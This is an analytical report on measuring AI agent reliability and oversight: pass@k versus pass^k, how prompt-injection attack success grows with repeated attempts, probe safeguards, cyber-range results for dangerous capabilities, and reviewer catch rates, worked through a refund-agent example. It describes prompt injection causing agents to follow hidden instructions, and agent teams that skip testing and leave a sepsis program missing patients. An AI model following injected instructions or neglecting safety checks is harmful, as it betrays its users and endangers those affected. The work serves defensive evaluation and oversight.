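As with ordinary tasks, applying the formula to an average rate usually overestimates how many targets an attacker will break. But if a company's agent is among the vulnerable 2%, an attacker still has an 88% chance of breaking it within three attempts.

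The average success rate can understate the risk when some attacks work better than others. Suppose one attack in a hundred always works on the refund agent and the others never do. An attacker who picks one at random and keeps repeating it has a 1% chance of success, even after 100 attempts. If the attacker instead picks at random before each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. An attacker who knows which attack works needs only one attempt.

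Published results show how much targets differ. The last column of the table below shows the formula's result if every target is as vulnerable as the average.

| Model | 1 attempt | Many attempts | If targets were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% (15 attempts) | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% (15 attempts) | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
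| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | over 99.99% |

The top two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the third from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the rows are weak evidence about which model is safer. The formula's estimate is nearly right for a handful of attempts but much too high for 100 or more, because by then the attacker has broken most of the weak targets and is left with the strong ones.

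### What developers report about prompt injection

All four rows measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the attack succeeds, the agent follows the instruction as though its user had given it.

The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on 37 scenarios, using 1,804 attacks that people had devised in public contests and that worked well across several models. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every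 prompt-injection test.

The low figures for Fable 5.1 are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the exact rate is uncertain. They also combine results from different kinds of work. With fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. For a company whose agent operates a computer through its screen, 4.1% is the better figure to plan with.

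A fixed collection of attacks doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the agent. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had trained on the scenarios it attacked, and it made 200 attempts on each. A separate browser test included ten attempts per scenario, using attacks originally developed against an older model.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that worked | Scenarios with at least one success | The same two figures with safeguards |
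|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the first three rows are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They protected 13 more scenarios against the earlier attacker but only two more against the stronger coding attacker, even though they cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters. Against the stronger attacker, they would therefore help greatly if it had one attempt but hardly at all if it had 200.

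The choice of measure can also change which model looks safest. With probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts against Fable 5.1, the lowest rate for any model, compared with 15.76% against Claude Sonnet 5. But it broke Fable 5.1 in 36 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in 35. A difference of one scenario may be chance, but Fable 5.1's lead per attempt clearly does not carry over to the number of scenarios broken.

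These results describe the system customers use, which includes more than one model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly related to hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Every successful attack in the two coding tests came through Opus 4.8. A company that switched off this fallback, or replaced the older model, would need new figures.

Many developers publish less. According to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how success rises with the number of attempts. A single score is not enough to estimate the risk from repeated attempts because it does not show whether the successes cluster on a few targets.

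At the other extreme, a very large k makes every model look breakable. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and that no model was immune. That is an average of about 21,000 attempts per model. A model with a 99.98% chance of resisting each attempt independently would still have had a 98% chance of failing at least once. The contest shows that none of the models is perfectly secure, but this result does not distinguish strong models from weak ones.

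### Best runs in tests of dangerous capabilities

Some tests measure whether a model could do serious harm if somebody wanted it to. In these tests, the model's success is the harmful event, so pass@k is again the cautious measure.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. A recent version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

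Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both completed the range "The Last Ones" in their best runs, so a report giving only best runs would rank them equal. That ranking is close to correct for an attacker who can restart freely. By the pass@k formula, Mythos Preview has a 97% chance of completing the range at least once in three attempts, and GPT-5.5 has a 71% chance. If the defenders notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, the chances fall to 60% and 30%. These estimates are rough, since GPT-5.5's 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

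Even when no run succeeds, the best run can give an early warning that a complete attack may be getting close. In an earlier comparison of seven models on the 32-step network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens, while the best single run by any model completed 22. Giving each run more computing time has a similar effect to allowing more attempts. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A claim about what a model cannot do should therefore state the budget for each run as well as the number of runs.

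Ten failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, because a model that completes a range 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing that often. An attacker who made ten attempts with the same model would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

### When attempts are not free

Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests "deliberately permissive". Real attackers usually cannot train on the exact system they target, and somebody is more likely to notice repeated attempts. If so, a figure for 200 attempts overstates the danger.

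Detection can make a large difference. Let p be the chance that an attempt works, and let δ be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. Each attempt then ends the contest with probability s = p + (1 − p)δ, because it either works or gets the attacker caught. As with the formula for automatic checkers, the chance of success within k attempts is:

(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

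With p = 1% and up to 100 attempts, the results are:

| Failed attempts that get the attacker shut out | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.2% |
| All | 1% |

Catching one failed attempt in ten removes most of the risk from retries. If every failed attempt is visible and ends the attack, only the single-attempt success rate matters.

Cost can also discourage attackers. If automatic refunds are capped at $200 and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attempt is worth at most $2 on average to a thief. If the thief needs a new account for every three attempts, and each account costs more than $6 to set up, carrying on loses money. Someone who wants to harm the shop rather than profit may carry on anyway.

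The objection is weaker when attackers can practise elsewhere. Anyone can buy access to a public model and try attacks on their own copy, where the shop's limits don't apply and its employees can't see the attempts. They wouldn't know the shop's exact instructions or tools, but their attacks might still work. In the browser test, Anthropic developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and 2.64% of attempts still worked on Fable 5.1 when it ran without safeguards.

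A limit on each user also does not stop an attacker who targets many users once each. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. Each agent receives only one attempt, so no inbox shows a suspicious series of failures. The attempts are not independent, because they all use the same attack. If it works on one agent, it may work on most of the others.

### Setting k from the limits in force

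A test should give the attacker as many attempts as the deployment would allow before somebody stopped the attack. For the refund agent, that is the number of accounts one person can use multiplied by the number of attempts allowed per account.

Suppose the shop locks an account after five refused requests, and one person can open 20 accounts before anyone connects them. Then k is 100, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the shop requires a separate verified payment card for each account, the same person might be able to open only four. If it also locks accounts after three refusals, k falls to 12 and the attacker's chance of success falls to 11%, with no change to the agent.

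A daily limit caps k only if somebody reviews the refusals. Otherwise, five attempts a day come to 150 in a month, which gives the attacker a 78% chance of success. Software must also enforce the limits. If the shop tells employees to watch for suspicious requests but has never tested whether they notice any, it should set δ to zero.

A company can adjust a published result to its own k if it knows how many attempts succeeded in each scenario. On computer use, Opus 5 with thinking enabled withstood every attack in 13 of 14 scenarios and failed in 5 of 200 attempts in the other. Estimated pass@12 is 27% for that scenario and zero for the rest, which averages 1.9%. At 200 attempts, the average rises to 7.1%, or one scenario in 14. Applying the formula to the pooled success rate of 0.18% across all scenarios would give 30% at 200 attempts, about four times too high. This conversion treats attempts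 as interchangeable, so it does not suit an attacker who improves from one attempt to the next. For such an attacker, the tester should allow exactly k attempts per scenario and count the scenarios broken.

A lower k also means fewer tests are needed to support the claim. Suppose the shop wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker succeeds at most 1% of the time. If the attacker gets 12 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be below 0.084%, and showing that takes about 3,600 test attacks in a row that all fail. If the attacker gets 100 attempts, it takes about 30,000.

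Even then, the result covers only attackers about as skilled as the testers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained a stronger automated attacker to find the remaining weaknesses. After 6,000 attempts failed in another case, the programmer Simon Willison warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, but they don't limit the success rate of a new kind of attack. Willison (2026) therefore advises against using an agent in production where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. The refund agent's $200 cap and daily limit on total refunds still hold against an attack that nobody has tested.

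## Writing the deployment claim and testing it for mismatches

A deployment claim is a written statement that a specific agent, doing specific work under specific oversight, will release no more than a certain share of errors. Readers can misinterpret a claim that omits the oversight. Someone told only that the refund agent "succeeds 94% of the time" will probably conclude that 6% of customers get the wrong refund, but that is true only if somebody always picks the best of five drafts.

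### A template for the claim

The table lists what a claim should contain and gives an example for the refund agent, with one employee approving each draft. The test counts are invented. The shop gets 1,000 requests a month and has enough staff to correct 100 wrong refunds.

| Part of the claim | Refund agent under human review |
|---|---|
| Agent version | The model, prompts, tools, settings and agent harness used in the test, with the date |
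| Task population | Refund requests from ordinary customers, drawn at random from the last three months |
| Oversight regime | One employee sees each draft with the order record and the refund policy, and approves, corrects or rejects it before any money moves |
| Catch rate | 70%, from 70 of 100 planted errors (95% interval 60% to 78%) |
| Permitted errors | Wrong refunds on at most 10% of requests, and no refund above the order total |
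| Trials | 1,000 requests with one trial each, of which 820 succeeded |
| Result | Released errors of 5.4%, and at most 8.1% with 95% confidence |
| What voids the claim | A change to the agent, the requests or the review, or a catch rate below 52% |

The deployment claim needs to identify the agent version in enough detail for someone to check that the deployed agent is the one that was tested. Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who handles their testing software's reports can currently edit them. They plan to sign each report and add digital fingerprints of the test definition, the agent revision and the model, so that an outside auditor could confirm what the test covered. Further training also creates a new version. Milletarì and Kundu point out that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model, and does not predict or limit what the model can do after more training.

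The permitted error rate should depend on the consequences of an error. Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), a consultancy's guide, reports that teams commonly require an average test score of at least 0.85 before they accept a change to an agent. It advises adjusting this threshold to how serious a failure would be, so that an agent issuing refunds faces a higher one than an agent summarising drafts. That is sensible, but a threshold on the agent's own score doesn't account for whether people review its output. The refund agent, which is right 82% of the time, would fail the 0.85 test, although only 5.4% of requests end in a wrong refund after review. An unreviewed agent that was right 90% of the time would pass, but it would release almost twice as many errors.

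One trial per request is enough, because the claim uses neither pass@5 nor pass^5.

The confidence bound has to account for uncertainty in two estimates. With 820 successes in 1,000 trials, the agent's true error rate could be as high as 20.5%. With 70 catches among 100 planted errors, employees could be missing as many as 39.6%. Multiplying these limits gives an upper bound of 8.1% on the rate of uncaught errors. Each of the two limits has about a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most about 5%. The bound is cautious because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once. A joint calculation gives about 7%.

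If the shop could tolerate wrong refunds on only 6% of requests, the estimate of 5.4% would meet that limit but the upper bound of 8.1% would not. The shop would have to test the agent on more requests as well as plant more errors. Even if it knew that the catch rate was exactly 70%, multiplying the agent's highest plausible error rate by 30% would still give 6.2%.

The 52% in the last row comes from the same calculation. If the agent is wrong on 20.5% of requests, released errors reach the 10% limit when the catch rate falls to about 51%. The catch rate can therefore fall somewhat before the shop must withdraw the claim, and the shop knows the threshold in advance.

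The claim should also include its assumptions. The 5.4% figure is correct only if employees correctly handle every request whose draft they reject. If they reject 10% of correct drafts as well as 70% of wrong ones, they do 20.8% of the requests by hand. If they get 2% of those wrong, released errors rise from 5.4% to 5.8%.

### Six correct figures for one agent

Each of these figures for the refund agent is correct, and each answers a different question.

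| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 94% | How often does at least one of five attempts at a request succeed? |
| pass@1 | 82% | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| pass^5 | 65% | How often do all five attempts at the same request succeed? |
| Released errors with resampling | 7.7% | How often does a wrong refund go out when a checker picks from up to five drafts? |
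| Released errors with review | 5.4% | How often does one go out when an employee approves a single draft? |
| Released errors alone | 18% | How often does one go out when nobody checks? |

Pass@5, pass@1 and pass^5 measure the agent alone, while the released-error rates also reflect any checks on its output before it reaches the customer. Only the 18% can be calculated from the agent's figures alone, as 1 minus pass@1. The other two also require the checker's error rates or the employees' catch rate, which a benchmark score doesn't include.

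### Common mismatches and their direction

A mismatch occurs when a deployment claim includes a reliability figure for one oversight arrangement but the company uses another. Here are seven examples for the refund agent.

| What the claim relies on | How the company uses the agent | Failures a reader would expect | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@5 of 94% | It pays at once | 6% | 18% |
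| pass@5 of 94% | A checker picks from up to five drafts | 6% | 7.7% wrong, and 2.1% with no accepted draft |
| "A person approves every refund" | Employees catch 70% of errors | 0% | 5.4% |
| "Our reviewer is right on 82% of drafts" | The reviewer approves everything | 3.2% | 18% |
| pass^5 of 65% | An employee reviews each draft | 35% | 5.4% |
| pass^5 of 65% | It serves five different customers alone | 35% chance of a mistake | 63% |
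| 1% of single attacks succeed | An attacker can make 100 attempts | 1% | 63% |

Quoting pass@5 for an agent that pays refunds immediately would lead the shop to approve the deployment by mistake, because 6% is within its 10% limit. The shop would then have 180 wrong refunds a month but only enough staff to correct 100.

Assuming perfect review produces a smaller error in this case, since the shop expects no wrong refunds and gets 54 a month. But the error is harder to discover, because a company that believes no errors get through has little reason to pay for an audit of approved refunds. Using the reviewer's overall accuracy as the catch rate is worse, because the claim would multiply the agent's 18% error rate by an 18% miss rate to get 3.2%.

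Only one of the seven makes the agent look worse than it is. A cautious manager who sees a pass^5 of 65% might reject the agent as a drafting tool because it "fails a third of the time". But when an employee reviews each draft, the released-error rate is 5.4%, which is within the limit. If handling a refund by hand takes 10 minutes, reviewing a draft takes 3, and employees redo by hand the 126 refunds a month whose drafts they reject, going without the agent adds about 96 hours of work a month. Nobody will notice the mistake, because the shop never sees the drafts the agent would have written.

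The attack figure is correct for an attacker who gets one attempt. The claim should instead give the chance of at least one success across all the attempts the shop's limits allow.

A reader can often find a mismatch by asking what someone would have to do for the quoted number to hold in practice. The 6% failure rate, for example, requires someone to recognise the right draft among five every time. If nobody in the company has that job, 6% is the wrong figure to quote for the deployment.

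### A checklist for somebody else's claim

The same reasoning gives a set of questions for judging a claim by a vendor, a colleague or a published paper.

1. Did somebody measure the figure, and where did they describe the test?
2. Is the tested agent, including its harness and safeguards, the one that will go into service?
3. Do the test tasks resemble the real work, including its awkward cases?
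4. How many attempts did the agent get at each task, and did one, any or all of them have to succeed?
5. If something chose among the attempts, will it be available in service, and did something more reliable grade the choice?
6. Who can stop a wrong output before it takes effect, and what share do they stop?
7. How many tasks and trials produced the figure, and how wide is its range?
8. Which errors count as failures, and what would the worst one cost?

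For example, OpenAI reported in 2021 that Codex-S solved 77.5% of 164 problems when using unit tests to choose from 100 attempts at each. The figure passes the first question because OpenAI measured it and described the test.

It does less well on the fifth. The same tests were used to choose a program and to grade it, so the chosen program could never be marked wrong, and the 77.5% is pass@100. Those tests are known to accept some wrong programs, so the share of correct solutions was probably lower. A programmer who writes good tests before asking for code might get close to 77.5%, but one without tests would probably get something nearer the 44.5% that Codex-S scored without them.

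Nobody reviewed the programs either, so the score doesn't measure how many errors a person would catch. If the 164 problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 83%. The score supports a claim about a team that has thorough tests and can make 100 attempts at each small, self-contained problem, but not a claim about code that goes straight into use.

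Running a recent agent twice on the same benchmark can produce several different but accurate scores. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* describes two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 70.6% in one run and 72.8% in the other, and 53 problems were solved in only one of the runs. It solved 66.4% of the problems both times and 77% at least once. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these four scores. A team that merges the first fix without review should use the average of the two runs, 71.7%, while 77% would suit a team that can recognise the right fix when the two runs disagree.

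A deployment claim should also quote the score of the version being deployed. R&D World (2026) compares scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 scored lower because a safety classifier sometimes interrupted it and handed the rest of the task to the older Opus 4.8. A company that runs Fable 5 should quote 84.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% using a different harness, Codex CLI, so the 0.9-point gap between it and Fable 5 could partly reflect the harness.

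### Tracing the 97% and 34%

In *The Evaluation Context Protocol*, Wattamwar and colleagues write that "empirical testing reveals" an agent may score 97% on pass@3 and only about 34% on pass^3. They cite a Digital Applied guide to building an evaluation pipeline, but don't name the model, the tasks or the number of trials.

Digital Applied's June 2026 guide contains the same pair. It calculates both figures from a 70% success rate and states that the pass^3 figures come from the formula. It also refers to an explainer by Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind.

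That explainer, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), calculates both measures for k = 3 using a hypothetical airline support agent that gets 70 of 100 flight changes right. The citations end there, and none of the three sources describes a test that produced these numbers. The worked example came to be described as "empirical testing" somewhere between the guide and the paper.

The arithmetic is right, but it describes a real agent only if every task is equally hard. On *E-Bench*, which tests agents that change live product data, the top model's pass@3 and pass^3 were 29 points apart, less than half the 63-point gap that Wattamwar and colleagues report. The explainer also treats pass^3 as the chance of correctly handling three consecutive requests from different customers, when it is the chance of handling the same request correctly three times.

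Wattamwar and colleagues also repeat another Digital Applied figure without its warning. Digital Applied reports that one model family preferred whichever answer came first in about 70% of comparisons, but warns that this figure comes from 2024 research on older models and treats it as a historical baseline. None of this counts against the protocol Wattamwar and colleagues propose, which they openly describe as lacking a controlled test, but it does mean that a company should not use the 97% and 34% figures as evidence about any agent.

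### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to describe both the system's accuracy and the human oversight around it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that this category covers listed uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, as well as certain products that need an outside safety assessment, such as MRI scanners. It would probably exclude a shop's refund agent but could include an agent that helps decide who receives a public benefit.

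*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

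*Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Guides written before the amendment, including Digital Applied's, still give August 2026. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether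 or not the design changes.

The Act does not specify how to measure accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing before the amendment, point out that the word refers to how well a system does its intended job, not to a particular statistic. At the time, no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling settled what level is appropriate. A European standard on accuracy was being drafted, but they expected it to cover procedure and leave the hardest choices to providers. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and these guidelines could go further.

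The articles also do not expressly require the accuracy figure to match the oversight. A provider could declare a pass@5 of 94% in one part of the instructions and describe an employee who approves a single draft in another. Both statements would be true, but a reader who combined them would get the error rate wrong. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not set a catch rate or require anyone to measure one. The requirement to perform consistently might suggest pass^k, but it could equally mean that performance should not decline over time.

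*Annex IV* comes closest to requiring such a match, since the provider must explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the specific system. Pass@5 would be hard to justify if nobody chooses among five attempts. However, the explanation belongs in the technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the Act does not list it among the contents of the instructions for use. A recital, or explanatory passage at the start of the Act, urges providers to keep this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

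A provider can close the gap voluntarily. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that separate metrics are easier to inspect than a combined score, which hides how much weight each part received. For a system like the refund agent, the provider would separately declare the 18% error rate before review, the 70% catch rate and the 5.4% released-error rate, and would list a change in the review among the circumstances that affect accuracy. A customer with less attentive reviewers could then replace the 70% with its own figure.

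## Re-checking the claim when oversight changes

The refund agent's deployment claim relies on employees catching 70% of its errors. If they start approving drafts faster and catch only 40%, the rate of released errors doubles from 5.4% to 10.8%, even though the agent hasn't changed. If the shop removes the review, the rate rises to 18%. At 1,000 requests a month, those rates mean 54, 108 and 180 wrong refunds, and the shop has enough staff to correct 100.

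Automating some approvals has a similar effect. Suppose software approves every refund under $50, which covers 60% of requests, and the agent is wrong equally often on small and large refunds. The rate of released errors is then 60% × 18% + 40% × 5.4%, or about 13%. The shop may accept errors on small refunds, but its claim of 5.4% is no longer true.

The claim can also fail when the number of requests grows. If requests double to 2,000 a month and employees still catch 70% of errors, the rate of released errors stays at 5.4%, but the shop has 108 wrong refunds to correct. If the same employees have only half as long for each draft, the search formula used earlier gives a rate of 9.9%. That is just within the shop's 10% limit, but it means 198 wrong refunds, about twice as many as the staff can correct. The shop should have lowered its limit to 5% when the volume doubled.

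### How approval habits change

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That could mean nearly all the commands are safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

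The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so a catch rate measured in a short test could be three times too high for a long working day. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

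People also review some decisions more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. A company that measures what share of errors its employees catch when reviewing plans therefore can't assume they will catch the same share when reviewing single actions.

Many users automate their approvals without waiting for the vendor. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

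An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the default setting required manual approval and people who like to delegate may also keep using the product longer.

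*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also found that people remain involved. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. Most of these were corrections made after the agent had finished its turn, when code on a laptop can still be fixed but a refund has already gone out. Both studies count how often people step in, but not the share of errors they stop.

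Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Users have to approve a stream of requests while pursuing their own goals, so they stop reading closely. As the agent does more of the work, they lose track of what it is doing and get less practice at the skills they would need to take over. They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers train models on human feedback, which may come from people who have stopped paying attention.

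The argument is plausible, and the drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with the part about fatigue. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is less direct, since much of it comes from older automation, chatbots and people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers, and regular practice at doing the work without the agent. If they are right about skills, employees at a shop that drops its review for a year and then brings it back may catch fewer than the 70% of errors they caught before.

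### Surveys of releases without review

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports survey results from VentureBeat, a technology news site. Among companies that use autonomous agents, the share that already let agents make some changes to live software or systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed this and 24% were working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

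About 118 of the 140 respondents to the August survey worked at companies that use autonomous agents. Renascence's summary of the July survey gives the sample as 108 enterprises. If both samples had been random, a 19-point drop would have a margin of error of roughly 12 or 13 points, so chance alone would probably not explain it.

However, the respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and the two surveys questioned separate groups. The share with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% to 53%. This doesn't explain the drop, since the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, but the groups may have differed in other ways. In an earlier survey of 157 enterprises, described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), the combined figure was about two thirds. The three figures, roughly 67%, 75% and 56%, don't establish a trend,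 but they suggest that many companies expect to change their oversight within a year. A claim that assumes human review would then need replacing.

### When a model replaces the reviewer

A company that runs short of reviewers may have another model review the work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Half said that the number of proposed changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents review their own code.

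A model reviewer can be much better than a person at catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers had blocked only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their decisions to the check would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. A person who saw only the commands that passed the check might do better, because they would have fewer requests to read.

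But a model reviewer can also add very little. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set safety and cost targets that no program could meet together. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the program caught.

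With Claude Mythos Preview, teams' programs scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

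Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the project manager, each with ordinary and safety-focused instructions. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to give everyone a written safety specification.

The study used only Claude models, and on a second programming task the same behaviours explained the gap less well. It also measured how teams balanced safety against cost, not the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer stops, so Srinivasan and colleagues provide no catch rate that a company could use. They do give a company good reason to measure its own. If the refund shop replaces its employee with a model, it should test the model on drafts known to be wrong, as it would any other checker.

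### What to log

The table shows what the shop's records would look like before and after the catch rate falls, assuming that employees approve every correct draft, time per draft follows the search formula, and a third of wrong refunds are eventually discovered.

| Record | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 40% | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts approved unchanged | 87.4% | 92.8% | Also rises when the agent improves |
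| Drafts overridden | 12.6% | 7.2% | Also falls when the agent improves |
| Average time per draft | 6 minutes | 2.6 minutes | Includes time when the employee is distracted |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 a month | 14 | 8 | Planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Wrong refunds found later, per month | 18 | 36 | Arrives late and misses silent errors |

The approval rate is the easiest of these to collect and to misinterpret. It would also rise to 92.8% if employees kept catching 70% of errors and the agent's error rate fell to 10.3%. Released errors would then be 3.1%, compared with 10.8% if the employees had become less careful. The shop can distinguish the two situations by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted.

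The shop could suspend the claim in any month when employees catch ten or fewer of 20 planted errors. This rule matches the claim's condition of a catch rate of at least 52%. If the true rate is still 70%, the shop would suspend the claim unnecessarily in about 5% of months. If the rate has fallen to 40%, the rule would detect the drop within a month 87% of the time. The planted errors add only about a tenth to the 180 that the agent makes.

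Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) recommend similar records in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft involving the benchmarking group MLCommons. Under their proposal, a bank can say that a person approves every important action an agent takes only if the approval log shows reviewers taking time over approvals and sometimes editing or rejecting what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever the software settings are, and a claim made for the stricter arrangement no longer holds.

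This rule is useful because it makes what reviewers do part of the claim. The proposal also requires each claim to have an expiry date and a list of changes that end it early, such as a new type of work, more consequential actions, the removal of an important control or a change of model. For the refund shop, an expiry date would prompt a new check even if no single change seemed large enough to require one.

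### What to recalculate and what to run again

*READY or Not* sorts changes into three groups. If only the assumptions about review, cost or the required success rate change, the company can recalculate from its existing records. If the definition of success changes, it can regrade the saved runs, as long as they contain enough information to apply the new definition. If the agent, its tools, its environment or the kind of work changes, the company has to run the agent again. The table applies these rules to the refund agent and adds the cases where the shop should remeasure the catch rate.

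| Change | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|
| It lowers the permitted error rate | Recalculate |
| Employees review faster, or volume grows with the same mix of requests | Measure the catch rate again and recalculate |
| A refund to the wrong card now counts as an error | Regrade the saved runs if they record the card, otherwise run the agent again |
| A model approves or rejects finished drafts | Test the model on saved drafts and recalculate |
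| A reviewer sends drafts back for the agent to revise | Run the agent again with the reviewer in place |
| The model, prompt, tools or agent harness changes | Run the agent again and measure the catch rate again |
| The shop starts selling a new kind of product | Run the agent on the new requests and measure the catch rate on them |

The two rows about reviewers who assess drafts differ because only one lets the reviewer request revisions. Approving or rejecting a finished draft does not change how the agent produced it, so the saved drafts are still valid. A revision request makes the agent do new work, which no saved run includes.

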